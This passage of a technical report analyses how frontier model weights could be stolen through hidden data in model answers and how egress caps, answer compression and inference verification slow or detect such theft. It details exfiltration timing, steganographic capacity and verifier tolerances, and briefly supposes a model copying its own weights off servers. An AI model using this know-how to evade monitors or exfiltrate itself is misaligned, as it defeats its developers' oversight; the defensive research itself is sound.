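Brown and colleagues applied the formulas to a model about the size of GPT-4, which they assumed to have 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, for a total of 3.6 TB. They assumed 100 million daily users and guessed that the intruder could control up to 0.2% of these accounts, or 200,000, before the operator would easily notice. They also assumed that 10% of each answer could carry hidden data, because published methods hide up to 5 bits in an English word that takes up 40 bits. The intruder could therefore divert 0.2% × 10% = 0.02% of the outgoing data.

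| What an average user receives each day | Data per user | Intruder's data per day | Time for 3.6 TB | Time after 32× compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 30 KB | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 MB | 31 GB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of audio | 30 MB | 607 GB | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 GB | 23 TB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

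According to the paper's summary, compression shortens a theft "from months to days", but this is true only of the second row. With text alone, compression shortens the theft from sixteen years to six months. With video, the thief could take the full 16-bit file in an afternoon.

The last three rows also assume that the machines holding the language model's weights can alter the images, audio and video. If separate servers produce those, only the text row applies to an intruder in the language model's servers.

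At compression ratios of 8–16×, which are more realistic than 32×, the theft would take 375–750 days in the text case and 7–15 days in the image case.

### When compression changes the outcome

Brown and colleagues used a 0.1% chance of detection per day because they assumed a careful intruder would keep it low, and they said the figure depends heavily on the situation. The table gives the thief's chance of success at that rate and at three higher ones.

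| Daily detection chance | Text, 16-bit file | Text, 32× smaller | Text and images, 16-bit file | Text and images, 32× smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 83% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 1% | Almost 0 | 15% | 31% | 96% |
| 5% | Almost 0 | Less than 0.01% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 20% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 44% |

In the image case at 0.1%, the thief would probably steal even the 16-bit file undetected, so compression adds only 11 points. At 5%, compression makes an almost hopeless theft likely to succeed. In the text case, compression makes a great difference at 0.1% but almost none at 5%, because even 188 days is far too long to go unnoticed.

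Multiplying p by the uncompressed transfer time is a quick way to distinguish these situations. The product is roughly the number of times the team would expect to detect the theft if it ran to the end. If the product is below about 0.1, the thief succeeds more than 90% of the time without compression, and if it is above about 100, the thief fails more than 95% of the time even with 32× compression. Compression can decide the outcome only between those values, and it matters most when the product is between 3 and 4.

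Compression ratios of 8–16× lower the thief's chance of success but still leave a substantial risk. In the image case, with a 5% detection chance, the success rate falls from 83% at 32× to 69% at 16× and 47% at 8×. A thief who simply copied an NVFP4 file from the server would need 33 days and succeed 18% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the 16-bit file. The operator's own compression therefore helps a thief who lacks the skill to compress the weights further.

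### Why another estimate gives one day

Rinberg and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, compare 1 TB of weights with 1 TB of text a day and conclude that a thief would need about one day. Brown and colleagues estimate 6,000 days, almost entirely because they assume the intruder can divert 0.02% of the traffic rather than all of it. The two groups differ little on model size and total traffic. In Brown and colleagues' estimate, a hundred million users receive 30 KB each, or 3 TB a day in total, so an intruder who could divert all of that traffic would need 1.2 days to take 3.6 TB of weights.

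Neither share is a forecast. A reader of Rinberg and colleagues' post objected that somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, but defended assuming the worst case because a cap on outgoing data holds however clever the intruder is. The result is also easy to adjust, since the theft would take ten days if the intruder diverted 10% of the traffic.

The 0.02% figure depends on a guess about the number of fake accounts. The campaign to copy Claude that Anthropic described in its June letter used almost 25,000 accounts, an eighth of the number Brown and colleagues allow. With that many accounts of average use, the theft in their text case would take 48,000 days. But an account that runs software agents all day can receive far more than ten pages of text, so the number of accounts alone doesn't limit how much an intruder can take.

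Rinberg and colleagues made an arithmetic error in calculating their figure of 1 TB a day. They started from traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. It handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or a trillion a day. At 2 bytes per token, that is 2 TB a day, but they calculated 500 GB. They then assumed that half the tokens were output and that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. With the error corrected, these assumptions give 4 TB a day. However, they noted that the output share was probably below half, and at 10% the result would be 0.8 TB a day, close to their original estimate.

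Another reader started from Google, which processed about a quadrillion tokens in July 2025. If 10% were output, that would be 200 TB a month, or 7 TB a day. The reader divided this among ten data centres, a number made up for illustration, to get 0.7 TB a day each. The reader then assumed sixteenfold growth over the next eight months and settled on 1–10 TB of output per data centre per day, and 1–10 TB for the size of the weights. Rinberg largely agreed. With those ranges, the theft would take between 2.4 hours and ten days if the intruder diverted all of a data centre's output, and longer if the intruder diverted less.

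### Traffic and model sizes in 2026

The estimate of sixteenfold growth turned out to be much too high. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives a figure of just over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about three times the figure for July 2025, ten months earlier.

The 10% output share also looks too high for much of today's traffic. Software agents send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at every step, so their input far exceeds their output. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that input made up 99% of agents' tokens in October, and that agents accounted for 79% of all tokens in November. If output made up 10% of the remaining tokens, the overall output share would be about 3%. Chat services such as ChatGPT probably have a higher output share than OpenRouter, whose customers include many developers.

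The table converts recent token counts into bytes of output text, at 2 bytes per token. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its APIs in March 2026, a figure that excludes ChatGPT. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion a minute for Google's APIs in October, up from 7 billion a year earlier.

| Service | Tokens per day, input and output | Output text if 1% is output | If 3% | If 10% |
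|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's APIs, March | 22 trillion | 0.4 TB | 1.3 TB | 4.3 TB |
| Google's APIs, October | 46 trillion | 0.9 TB | 2.8 TB | 9.2 TB |
| OpenRouter, late November | 36 trillion | 0.7 TB | 2.1 TB | 7.1 TB |
| All Google products, May | 107 trillion | 2.1 TB | 6.4 TB | 21 TB |

A few terabytes a day for a whole company is therefore a better guess than a few terabytes for each data centre. With ten sites, each would send roughly 0.1–1 TB a day. Ordinary uncompressed text takes more than 4 bytes per token, which would about double these figures. But companies divide their traffic among many models, so the servers that hold the largest model send only part of it.

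There are also more users now than Brown and colleagues assumed. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion, twelve times their figure of 100 million, though not all of those people use the service every day. If they did, and the other assumptions held, the time in the text case would fall from 6,000 days to 500. But Brown and colleagues' estimate of ten pages per user may have been too high. It implies 500 billion words a day, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's output at 100 billion in February 2024.

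Models have grown too. The reader who replied to Rinberg and colleagues cites Elon Musk as saying that Grok-5 will have 6 trillion parameters, which would take 3.4 TB in NVFP4 and 0.75 TB at 1 bit per weight. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is the largest model in these estimates whose size anyone can check. The next table gives transfer times for a closed model of that size at a site that sends out 0.2 TB a day.

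| Share of traffic diverted | 16 bits (5.6 TB) | NVFP4 (1.6 TB) | 1 bit (0.35 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 days | 8 days | 42 hours |
| 10% | 280 days | 79 days | 18 days |
| 1% | 8 years | 2 years | 175 days |
| 0.02% | 383 years | 108 years | 24 years |

Small files get much less protection from their size. Some companies run a public model with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on their own data. Rinberg and colleagues take 100 MB as a typical adapter size and 1 GB as a small team's daily traffic. An intruder who used all of that traffic to send out the adapter would need 2.4 hours.

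### Where the formulas go wrong

Assuming a constant daily chance of detection understates the chance that a long theft will succeed. The formula treats the days as independent, but a monitor that misses a method one day will often miss it the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the monitor cannot detect the theft at all, and otherwise it has a 10% chance of detecting it each day. The chance of detection on the first day is still 5%, as in the earlier example, but the thief's chance of getting the 16-bit file out in 118 days rises from 0.2% to 50%. The chance for the compressed file rises only from 83% to 84%, because that theft is so short.

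The chance of detection also depends on how much the intruder sends, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge their model ignores. Suppose the team has a 0.1% chance of noticing the intruder each day, and every terabyte sent adds 0.1 to the expected number of detections. In the image case, the uncompressed theft would then succeed 62% of the time instead of 89%, while the compressed one would still succeed more than 98% of the time. Compression therefore matters more than the simple formula implies, because it reduces the amount sent as well as the time. However, the formula also ignores the computing power needed to compress terabytes of weights on the owner's own machines, which somebody may notice.

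Detection stops a theft only when the team acts on it. If cutting off the servers takes two days, the thief has to stay hidden only until two days before the transfer ends. With a 5% daily chance of detection, that raises the thief's chance of success in the compressed image case from 83% to 92%. If the transfer takes less time than the response, detection cannot stop it.

Brown and colleagues count a theft as a failure if the team detects it before the last byte leaves. An incomplete copy may still be useful, since some models keep most of their coding ability with half their experts removed. In the image case, a thief who needed only half the 16-bit file would succeed 5% of the time instead of 0.2%. An intruder might also return later for the rest. To counter this, Brown and colleagues tried periodically changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken at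 different times would not fit together. They found that an intruder could easily undo this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

Brown and colleagues pool all of a company's traffic, which assumes that the intruder can use every server. The four-chip NVFP4 server in the earlier cost example produces only about 1,700 output tokens per second, or 0.3 GB a day. Even if the intruder used all of that output, stealing a trillion-parameter model at 1 bit per weight would take 420 days. With 1,000 such servers, it would take ten hours. A company's servers usually run the same software, so a flaw that gives an intruder access to one may give access to many. Rinberg describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

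Neither formula covers an employee with a portable drive, a thief who removes the hardware, or a network route the owner has forgotten, such as backups or error logs, that carries more data than the answers do. A result of 24 years means only that the route used in the calculation is slow.

### The inputs that matter most

The table ranks the inputs by how much the answer changes as each one varies across its plausible range. Most affect the transfer time, while the detection chance affects the expected number of detections during the theft.

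| Input | Range | Largest change | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of data the servers send | Text only, up to text with video | 38,500× | The company |
| Share an intruder could divert | 0.02–100% | 5,000× | The company, from tests |
| Servers an intruder could control | 1–1,000 | 1,000× | The company |
| Daily detection chance | 0.1–5% | 50× | The company, from tests |
| Compression by the thief | None, up to 1 bit per weight | 16× from 16 bits, 4.5× from NVFP4 | Published research, or the company's own tests |
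| Text sent per site each day | 0.1–1 TB | 10× | The company; public token counts are a rough guide |
| Number of parameters | 1–6 trillion | 6× | The company, if the model is closed |

Compression is one of the better-understood inputs. If an assessor assumes that the thief will compress the model to between 1 and 2 bits per weight, the remaining uncertainty is only a factor of 2. All the inputs above compression in the table depend on how the company has built its network, which outsiders can't see.

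An outside assessor should therefore ask for the size of the weights as stored, the cap on each group of servers that holds them, and a list of every route the cap covers. The assessor also needs to know how many groups share the same software and administrators, and how long the team takes to cut off a server after an alarm.

The detection chance is the hardest figure to verify, and the company should support it with staged thefts rather than an opinion. Even staged thefts give only a rough estimate. If a team stages 30 independent one-day thefts and detects three, the daily detection chance could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. In the compressed image case, the thief's chance of success would then be anywhere from about a third to more than 90%.

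If the company will disclose only one figure, it should be the enforced cap on all data leaving the machines that hold the weights. Dividing the model's size at 1 bit per weight by that cap gives a worst-case time that doesn't depend on estimates of the diverted share or the detection chance. If that time is shorter than the company needs to notice a theft and respond, the cap is too high.

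## Limiting how much data can leave the servers

An egress limit caps how much data an intruder can send out in a day, even if the intruder controls every server behind it. It works without anyone noticing the theft. But the cap has to be high enough for the traffic that customers and staff need, and an intruder can use that capacity too.

### Setting the limit

The owner starts by listing every legitimate flow of data out of the servers that hold the weights. For example, a site might send its customers 200 GB of text answers a day. If those answers make up 3% of all tokens, the prompts come to about 6,500 GB a day. The other volumes in the table are illustrative.

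| Flow | Volume | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | 200 GB a day | Send through the meter |
| Copies of prompts, for safety checks | 6,500 GB a day | Record them before they reach the servers |
| The model's hidden reasoning, for safety checks | 1,000 GB a day | Check it inside |
| Error reports and performance figures | 50 GB a day | Summarise inside, send only the summary |
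| Model files for other sites | 560 GB per NVFP4 copy | Use a separate route that two people must approve |

Only the answers and a small summary have to pass through the meter. The prompts don't, because the gateway, a separate server that receives customers' requests and returns the answers, already has them and can record them. If the servers sent the prompts back out with their logs, the cap would have to be more than 30 times higher. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), introducing limits also improved the company's detection of attacks, because it had to work out how data leaves its systems.

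The meter must be outside the servers it monitors, because an intruder who controls a server can falsify any count that the server keeps. It should be a separate device on the only connection out, with its own administrators. It can be very simple. In the comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg estimates that enforcing the limit should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows.

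The meter should count whole packets, including their addressing information, because an intruder could put data there as well. Sending one token at a time would then use much more of the data limit, since a 2-byte token in an ordinary internet packet comes with at least 40 bytes of addressing. If each message to the gateway instead carries ten tokens for each of 128 conversations, the addressing adds less than 2%, and the gateway can still pass the tokens to customers a few at a time.

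A cap must also allow for peaks in traffic. Suppose the example site, which averages 8.3 GB an hour, sends 21 GB an hour at its busiest. A constant cap of 21 GB an hour would allow about 500 GB a day, 300 GB more than customers use. A trillion-parameter model at 1 bit per weight takes up 125 GB, so an intruder could send it out through the spare capacity in about ten hours.

Engineers handle peaks in traffic with a token bucket, in which the "tokens" are units of allowance rather than text. The site's allowance grows by 10 GB an hour, and up to 60 GB can accumulate unused. Four busy hours use 84 GB and add 40 GB, so they reduce the accumulated allowance by 44 GB, which a full 60 GB reserve can cover. The site can now send only 240 GB a day on average. That leaves 40 GB a day spare, and an intruder who used only the spare capacity would need about three days to copy the weights.

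The token bucket helps much less against an intruder who doesn't mind shutting customers out. That intruder could use the saved allowance to send 60 GB at once, then send the remaining 65 GB at 10 GB an hour, finishing in 6.5 hours, compared with six hours under the constant cap. People would notice the outage, but perhaps too late to stop the theft.

The owner also has to decide what happens when the site reaches its cap. An alarm alone would not limit traffic, but stopping all traffic could take the service down during a popular product launch. A sensible compromise is to raise an alarm when traffic runs well above the forecast, then delay work that can wait and send new requests to other sites, and stop everything only at the cap. Raising the cap should require two people and a waiting period. Otherwise an intruder could cause an outage and rely on tired engineers to lift the limit.

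### How a model's output compares with its weights

The Rinberg post builds on a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt argued that a top model's useful output may be small compared with its weights. He reasoned that a company expecting its best model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training would do better to spend more on training, so he expected use to involve at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as training. Most of those are prompts, which don't have to leave the servers. He assumed 20 training tokens per parameter, so the number of output tokens could be of roughly the same order as the number of parameters.

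Many models no longer follow that recipe, because companies often train small models on much more text to reduce running costs. Alibaba trained Qwen2-7B on about 1,000 tokens per parameter. Greenblatt recognised that his argument was weaker for such models.

He illustrated the idea with a guess about GPT-6. He assumed that its weights would take up 100 TB even after compression, and that it would write enough text to give each of the world's 8 billion people a 100,000-token book. If the company could compress that text to 0.1 bits per token, it would take up 10 TB. An intruder who replaced all of it with weight data would then get out only a tenth of the weights.

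The guess about output has held up better than the one about size. OpenAI's APIs handled 22 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If 3% were output, that is about 120 trillion tokens in six months, fairly close to the 200 trillion that Greenblatt got from a second calculation. But Kimi K3 takes up only 5.6 TB at 16 bits per weight and 0.35 TB at 1 bit. Even at 0.1 bits per token, 120 trillion tokens come to 1.5 TB, about four times the size of the 1-bit file. An intruder who diverted all of that output would need about six weeks to send out the 1-bit file.

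Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 25% that limiting outgoing data could fairly cheaply stop anyone from stealing the weights without physically entering the data centre. He thought there was about a 60% chance that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without that guarantee. These were informal estimates, and he said he was not a security expert. The first seems optimistic for models of today's size, but the second seems reasonable because a slower theft is easier to catch.

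Greenblatt later became somewhat less hopeful, because companies, OpenAI in particular, had moved towards smaller models that reason for longer. He guessed, with very low confidence, that OpenAI's o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which would take up 12.5 GB at 1 bit each. He thought the change mattered less than it might seem, because a company doesn't have to send customers the reasoning. If a model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, only the 500 tokens have to leave the servers.

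### Compressing the answers

The owner can lower the cap without serving fewer customers by compressing the text before it reaches the meter. Language models are good at this because they predict text well. In arithmetic coding, the sender and receiver run the same small model, and each token takes up a number of bits that depends on the probability the model gave it:

bits for a token = log₂(1 ÷ probability)

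A token takes 0.07 bits to encode if the small model assigned it a 95% probability, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. The small model has to run both inside and outside the protected servers, so it should be one whose theft would do little harm.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested this on real conversations with chatbots. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, to specialise the compressing model in each of ten topics. The next table shows the size of the text after compression, relative to roughly 2 bytes per token. The fourth column uses their round figures of 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of text a day. The last column applies the same compression to the 200 GB site, with the token bucket scaled down to match, assuming that the intruder shuts out every customer to take the 125 GB file.

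| Method | Text remaining | Ratio | Time to send 1 TB of weights | Time to send the 125 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1× | 1 day | 6.5 hours |
| gzip, a standard compression program | 77% | 1.3× | 1.3 days | 10 hours |
| General language model | 18% | 5.6× | 5.6 days | 2.6 days |
| Language model with adapters | 9% | 11× | 11 days | 5.5 days |
| Shortened answers | 3.9% | 26× | 26 days | 13 days |
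| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 0.37% | 270× | 270 days | 140 days |

The Rinberg post rounds the last four results for 1 TB of weights to 5, 10, 20 and 250 days.

Compression with adapters is the most useful result, because customers get exactly the text the model wrote. The gain varied by topic. Code shrank to 28% of its size with the general model and 10% with the right adapter, while fiction and role-play shrank to 11% with the general model and 5% with the right adapter. The system has to choose an adapter before it has the answer, and the method picked the right topic from the prompt only 55% of the time. The text still shrank to 10% of its size, because even the wrong adapters helped.

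The extra computation is modest. The compressing model had 7 billion parameters and has to run on both sides of the meter. For a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, that adds about 13% to the arithmetic. Reliability is a harder problem. Both copies of the small model must produce exactly the same probabilities, but different chips, or even different groupings of requests, can change the last digits. A tiny mismatch early in an answer can turn the rest into nonsense. An operator would need to check each decompressed answer and resend the failures in a simpler format, and the cap would need to leave room for the resent data.

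A thief can also compress the weights before sending them out. With no compression, 2 TB of weights would take two days to leave at 1 TB a day. If the thief compresses the weights to 1 bit each, and the owner compresses the text to 9% of its original size and lowers the daily limit to match, the theft takes 1.4 days. Compressing text therefore roughly cancels out what a skilled thief gains by compressing weights.

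The researchers reached 3.9% by asking Claude Opus to rewrite its own solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible. The rewrites were about four times shorter, though each word was harder to predict. The 3.9% figure is still about 0.6 bits for each token of the original answer, six times what Greenblatt hoped for. Choosing the most compressible of several solutions changed accuracy by only a few points. But maths problems have answers that a program can check, and a customer who wants an explanation may not accept the short version.

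### Ten yes-or-no answers

In the most extreme method, a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. A copy of Haiku on the protected servers can generate the same questions, so only the ten answers have to leave, at one bit each. A typical Opus answer to a competition maths problem takes about 18,000 bits.

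Rinberg and colleagues took the problems that Haiku had got wrong but a stronger model could solve, and counted how many were answered correctly afterwards. They also ran a version in which Haiku answered its own questions.

| Test | Corrected with Opus's answers | Corrected with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, geometry | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 37.9% | 36.4% |
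| AIME (competition maths) | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Most of Haiku's improvement came from checking its own work. Opus's ten bits added between one and nine points on four of the tests, and on AIME Haiku did better without them. The highest figure in the paper, 72%, comes from only 12 problems. Opus also had the correct solution when it answered, which it would not have for a real customer's question. Asking 100 questions instead of ten hardly helped.

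The method is therefore not ready for use. It fails on most of the problems for which a customer would need the larger model, and the researchers did not test it on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing. A company could send the full compressed answer whenever the questions failed, but that would undo most of the reduction in data. If the questions worked for 30% of answers and the company sent the rest at 9% of their original size, the average would be 6.3%. In the 1 TB example, the theft would then take 16 days, which is longer than 11 days but far short of 270.

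Rinberg and colleagues also sketch a tiered system in which the most capable model sends only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model that writes the text. They point out that this helps only if theft of the weaker model would be much less dangerous.

### What companies have published

Anthropic has published the most about limits of this kind. It introduced "preliminary" ones among more than 100 new security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Most of the measures it described follow established practice at other companies, but it called this one experimental. Anthropic expected the permitted transfer rates to become low enough, over time, that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before being detected, which implies that the rates were not yet that low.

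The company designed these protections to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted attacks by states. Their scope excluded targeted attacks by states, insiders who can access the weights, and about ten other groups with state-level resources.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. This claim is modest and believable, though a thief could compress the weights first. Neither the 2025 report nor the February one gives the actual limits, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take.

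Anthropic's second Risk Report followed in August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report's appendix on weight security lists ten controls, including egress limits, and the public version blacks out caveats on six without identifying which. The report still excludes attacks by sophisticated insiders and by governments that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers.

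The company also expects the job to get harder. It is adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. As the company makes other routes more difficult, by verifying customers and making its models' answers harder to learn from, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

A model could also try to copy its own weights off the servers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from doing this. An egress limit is one of the few defences that would apply equally to a model and a human thief, provided that the model cannot change the meter that tracks outgoing data.

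Anthropic may go further and isolate some of its servers. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It now plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". A server that answers customers cannot be fully isolated, so these environments will still need a narrow, metered route out.

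OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a different control, which lets its research systems send data only to internet destinations on an approved list. This stops a thief from sending the weights straight to an unknown server. But it doesn't limit how much data leaves, and a company that sells access to a model has to let answers go to millions of customers.

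Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities it covers, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates, insiders or states, and even SL4 is not meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The framework recommends these levels for models that reach certain thresholds, so it doesn't show what protections Google has in place.

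### How much time the cap has to buy

Rinberg divides thefts into three kinds by speed. Some finish before anyone can react, some take days or weeks, and some take so long, perhaps two years, that newer models have replaced the stolen one. A cap on outgoing data is supposed to turn the first kind into the second. Defenders then have to use monitoring and response to stop the theft or delay it until the weights are no longer worth having.

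An incident at Anthropic suggests how much time a company might need to detect and stop an intruder. In 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling companies obtained a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, ai.rud.is reports. The contractors got no weights. Detection took far longer than the response, so a cap that delays theft by only a few hours is of little use against an intruder who avoids notice.

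At the example site, an intruder who used only the spare capacity would need three days to steal the weights without text compression and 35 days with adapters, which is comfortably more than two weeks. An intruder who shut out all the customers would finish in 5.5 days even with adapters, but staff should notice a complete outage within minutes. An intruder who took over only some of the real answers would be harder to catch, because neither the cap nor an outage would reveal the theft.

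### Images, staff files and small models

Images, audio and video can make a cap useless, because they take up far more space than text. The usual solution is to generate media on separate servers, which hold only the media model's weights. The language model then sends a 100-token description, which is about 200 bytes, instead of a 1.5 MB image.

Limiting outgoing data is harder when one model generates both text and images. Some of these models first write an image as a sequence of codes, which a smaller program turns into pixels. That program can run outside the protected servers, so they send only the codes. If an image takes 1,000 codes of 2 bytes each, that is 2 KB. A model that produces pixels or sound directly would need a much higher cap, so its owner would have to rely on other defences.

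Staff also need to move large files. Under a cap of 240 GB a day, a 2 TB copy of a model would take more than eight days to reach another site. Engineers need a faster route, and a thief will look for it. The route should accept only fixed destinations, encrypt the weights so that only the receiving site's hardware can decrypt them, and require a second person's approval. Researchers can do most other work, such as reading logs and running experiments, inside the protected area. This slows them down, and people under pressure will ask for exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining work.

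No workable cap protects small models. The 1.7 GB file of a 3-billion-parameter model would fit easily into the example site's saved allowance. For the 100 MB adapter in the Rinberg post, the best lossless compression would extend the theft only from 2.4 hours to a day. The owner should use the strictest cap for the largest models and protect the others mainly by controlling who can reach them. Each model should have its own servers and its own cap, because sharing a connection with a busy small model would require a higher cap, which would make a large model easier to steal.

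A cap also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model on the servers. Greenblatt thought this could still cause huge problems but was probably much less bad than the weights being stolen.

### Research ideas need different protection

Some of a company's most valuable secrets are far too small for a cap on outgoing data to protect. These include algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define in RAND's report on research know-how as the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole a year's worth of these insights could therefore do nearly three times as much with the same chips.

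These ideas exist in code, documents and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. RAND lists 44 ways of obtaining them. The experts it consulted considered threats involving people, such as informants and careless employees, highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to leading states.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only the information they need. RAND sets out five insight security levels to match the five for weights. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of data and a programme to detect disloyal insiders. The fourth and fifth may require shielded buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. A company might need government help to manage some of these measures.

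Restrictions this severe would interfere with research much more than a meter on a cable does. A company can reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas, such as RAND's example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. But stolen weights reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a company that wants to protect its ideas has to secure its weights first.

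## Checking model outputs for hidden data

An egress limit must still let answers through to customers. An intruder who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in answers sent to an accomplice with an ordinary account. Inference verification defends against this. The owner re-runs a sample of requests on a trusted machine, the verifier, and checks that the answers sent out are the ones the model should have given.

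### Replaying an answer

The check works because a model's choice of tokens only looks random. The serving software chooses among likely tokens with the help of random numbers, which it generates from a starting value, the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. In the method that vLLM and many other programs use, the software adds one random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Here is how that might work for "the cat sat on the":

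| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4.00 | 0.10 | 4.10 |
| sofa | 2.00 | 2.08 | 4.08 |
| roof | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With this seed, an honest server sends "mat". Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, turn this into a check with five steps:

1. A trusted system outside the inference server sets the seed for each request and records the prompt, the seed and the answer.
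2. The verifier picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the model once over the prompt and the answer together, which gives the scores at every position.
4. It adds the same random numbers and works out which token should have come next at each position.
5. It compares these tokens with the ones the server sent, and alerts the security team if the differences are too large or too frequent.

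In the third step, the verifier reads the recorded answer instead of writing its own, because a single different word early in a new answer would change everything after it and make the comparison useless.

### Why honest machines disagree

Even with the same seed, two uncompromised machines sometimes choose different tokens, because computers round the result of each addition. Suppose a chip keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,000, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. The order depends on the chip's design, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together.

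The effect on the final text is small but measurable. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing only the number of requests processed together altered 0.3–1.3% of tokens in five open models. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, and the answers branched at about 5% of positions. On their own machine, where they controlled the load, a Llama model's answers branched at 0.2% of positions.

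An operator can remove most of this variation with software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this usually slows the model down and works only if the server and the verifier use the same type of chip. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for the variation. In the example, a rounding difference of 0.03 could put "sofa" first, so the verifier should accept "sofa" but not "roof", whose total is 4.6 lower. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) score each token by this gap between totals. They found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and that the rest usually had only two or three plausible alternatives.

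### How much can still get through

The tolerance leaves an intruder a little room. If the verifier would accept only one token at some position, the intruder can't convey anything there without risking detection. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit. The limit is therefore:

hidden bits per token ≤ average of log₂(number of tokens the verifier would accept)

If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, that comes to 0.02 bits per token.

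Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they kept the capacity for hidden data below 0.5% of the traffic, which would slow a theft by more than 200×. Stealing 1 TB of weights from a server that sends 1 TB of text a day would take over 200 days instead of one. The limit holds whatever encoding the intruder uses, even if the accomplice knows the seeds.

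The 200× slowdown is relative to having no defence, when an intruder could replace every answer with weight data at about 17 bits per token. Customers would notice that immediately. Brown and colleagues assumed an intruder who hides 5 bits per English word, or 3.75 per token. The check allows at most about 0.09 bits per token, which would slow that intruder by about 40×. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) tested six models and found slowdowns of 146–254× on ordinary traffic but only 60–118× in the worst case.

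The paper by Rinberg and colleagues gives two different false-positive rates per token: "< 10⁻²" (1%) in the abstract and "10⁻²%" (0.01%) in the list of contributions. At a 1% rate, 95% of 300-token answers would have at least one honest token flagged, compared with 3% at a 0.01% rate.

The lower figure is probably right, judging by a later test of the same classifier on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In one set of 1,000 harmless runs, 1.6% finished without an alarm. This implies that only about four of the 250 test answers contained a flagged token, and that roughly 0.01% of all tokens were flagged. Even at that rate, a company that replayed a billion tokens a day would get 100,000 false flags a day, so it couldn't treat each one as an incident.

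### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, provide a method. They first measure how often harmless answers contain a mismatch with at least a certain gap between the totals. The monitor then keeps a running evidence score, which starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

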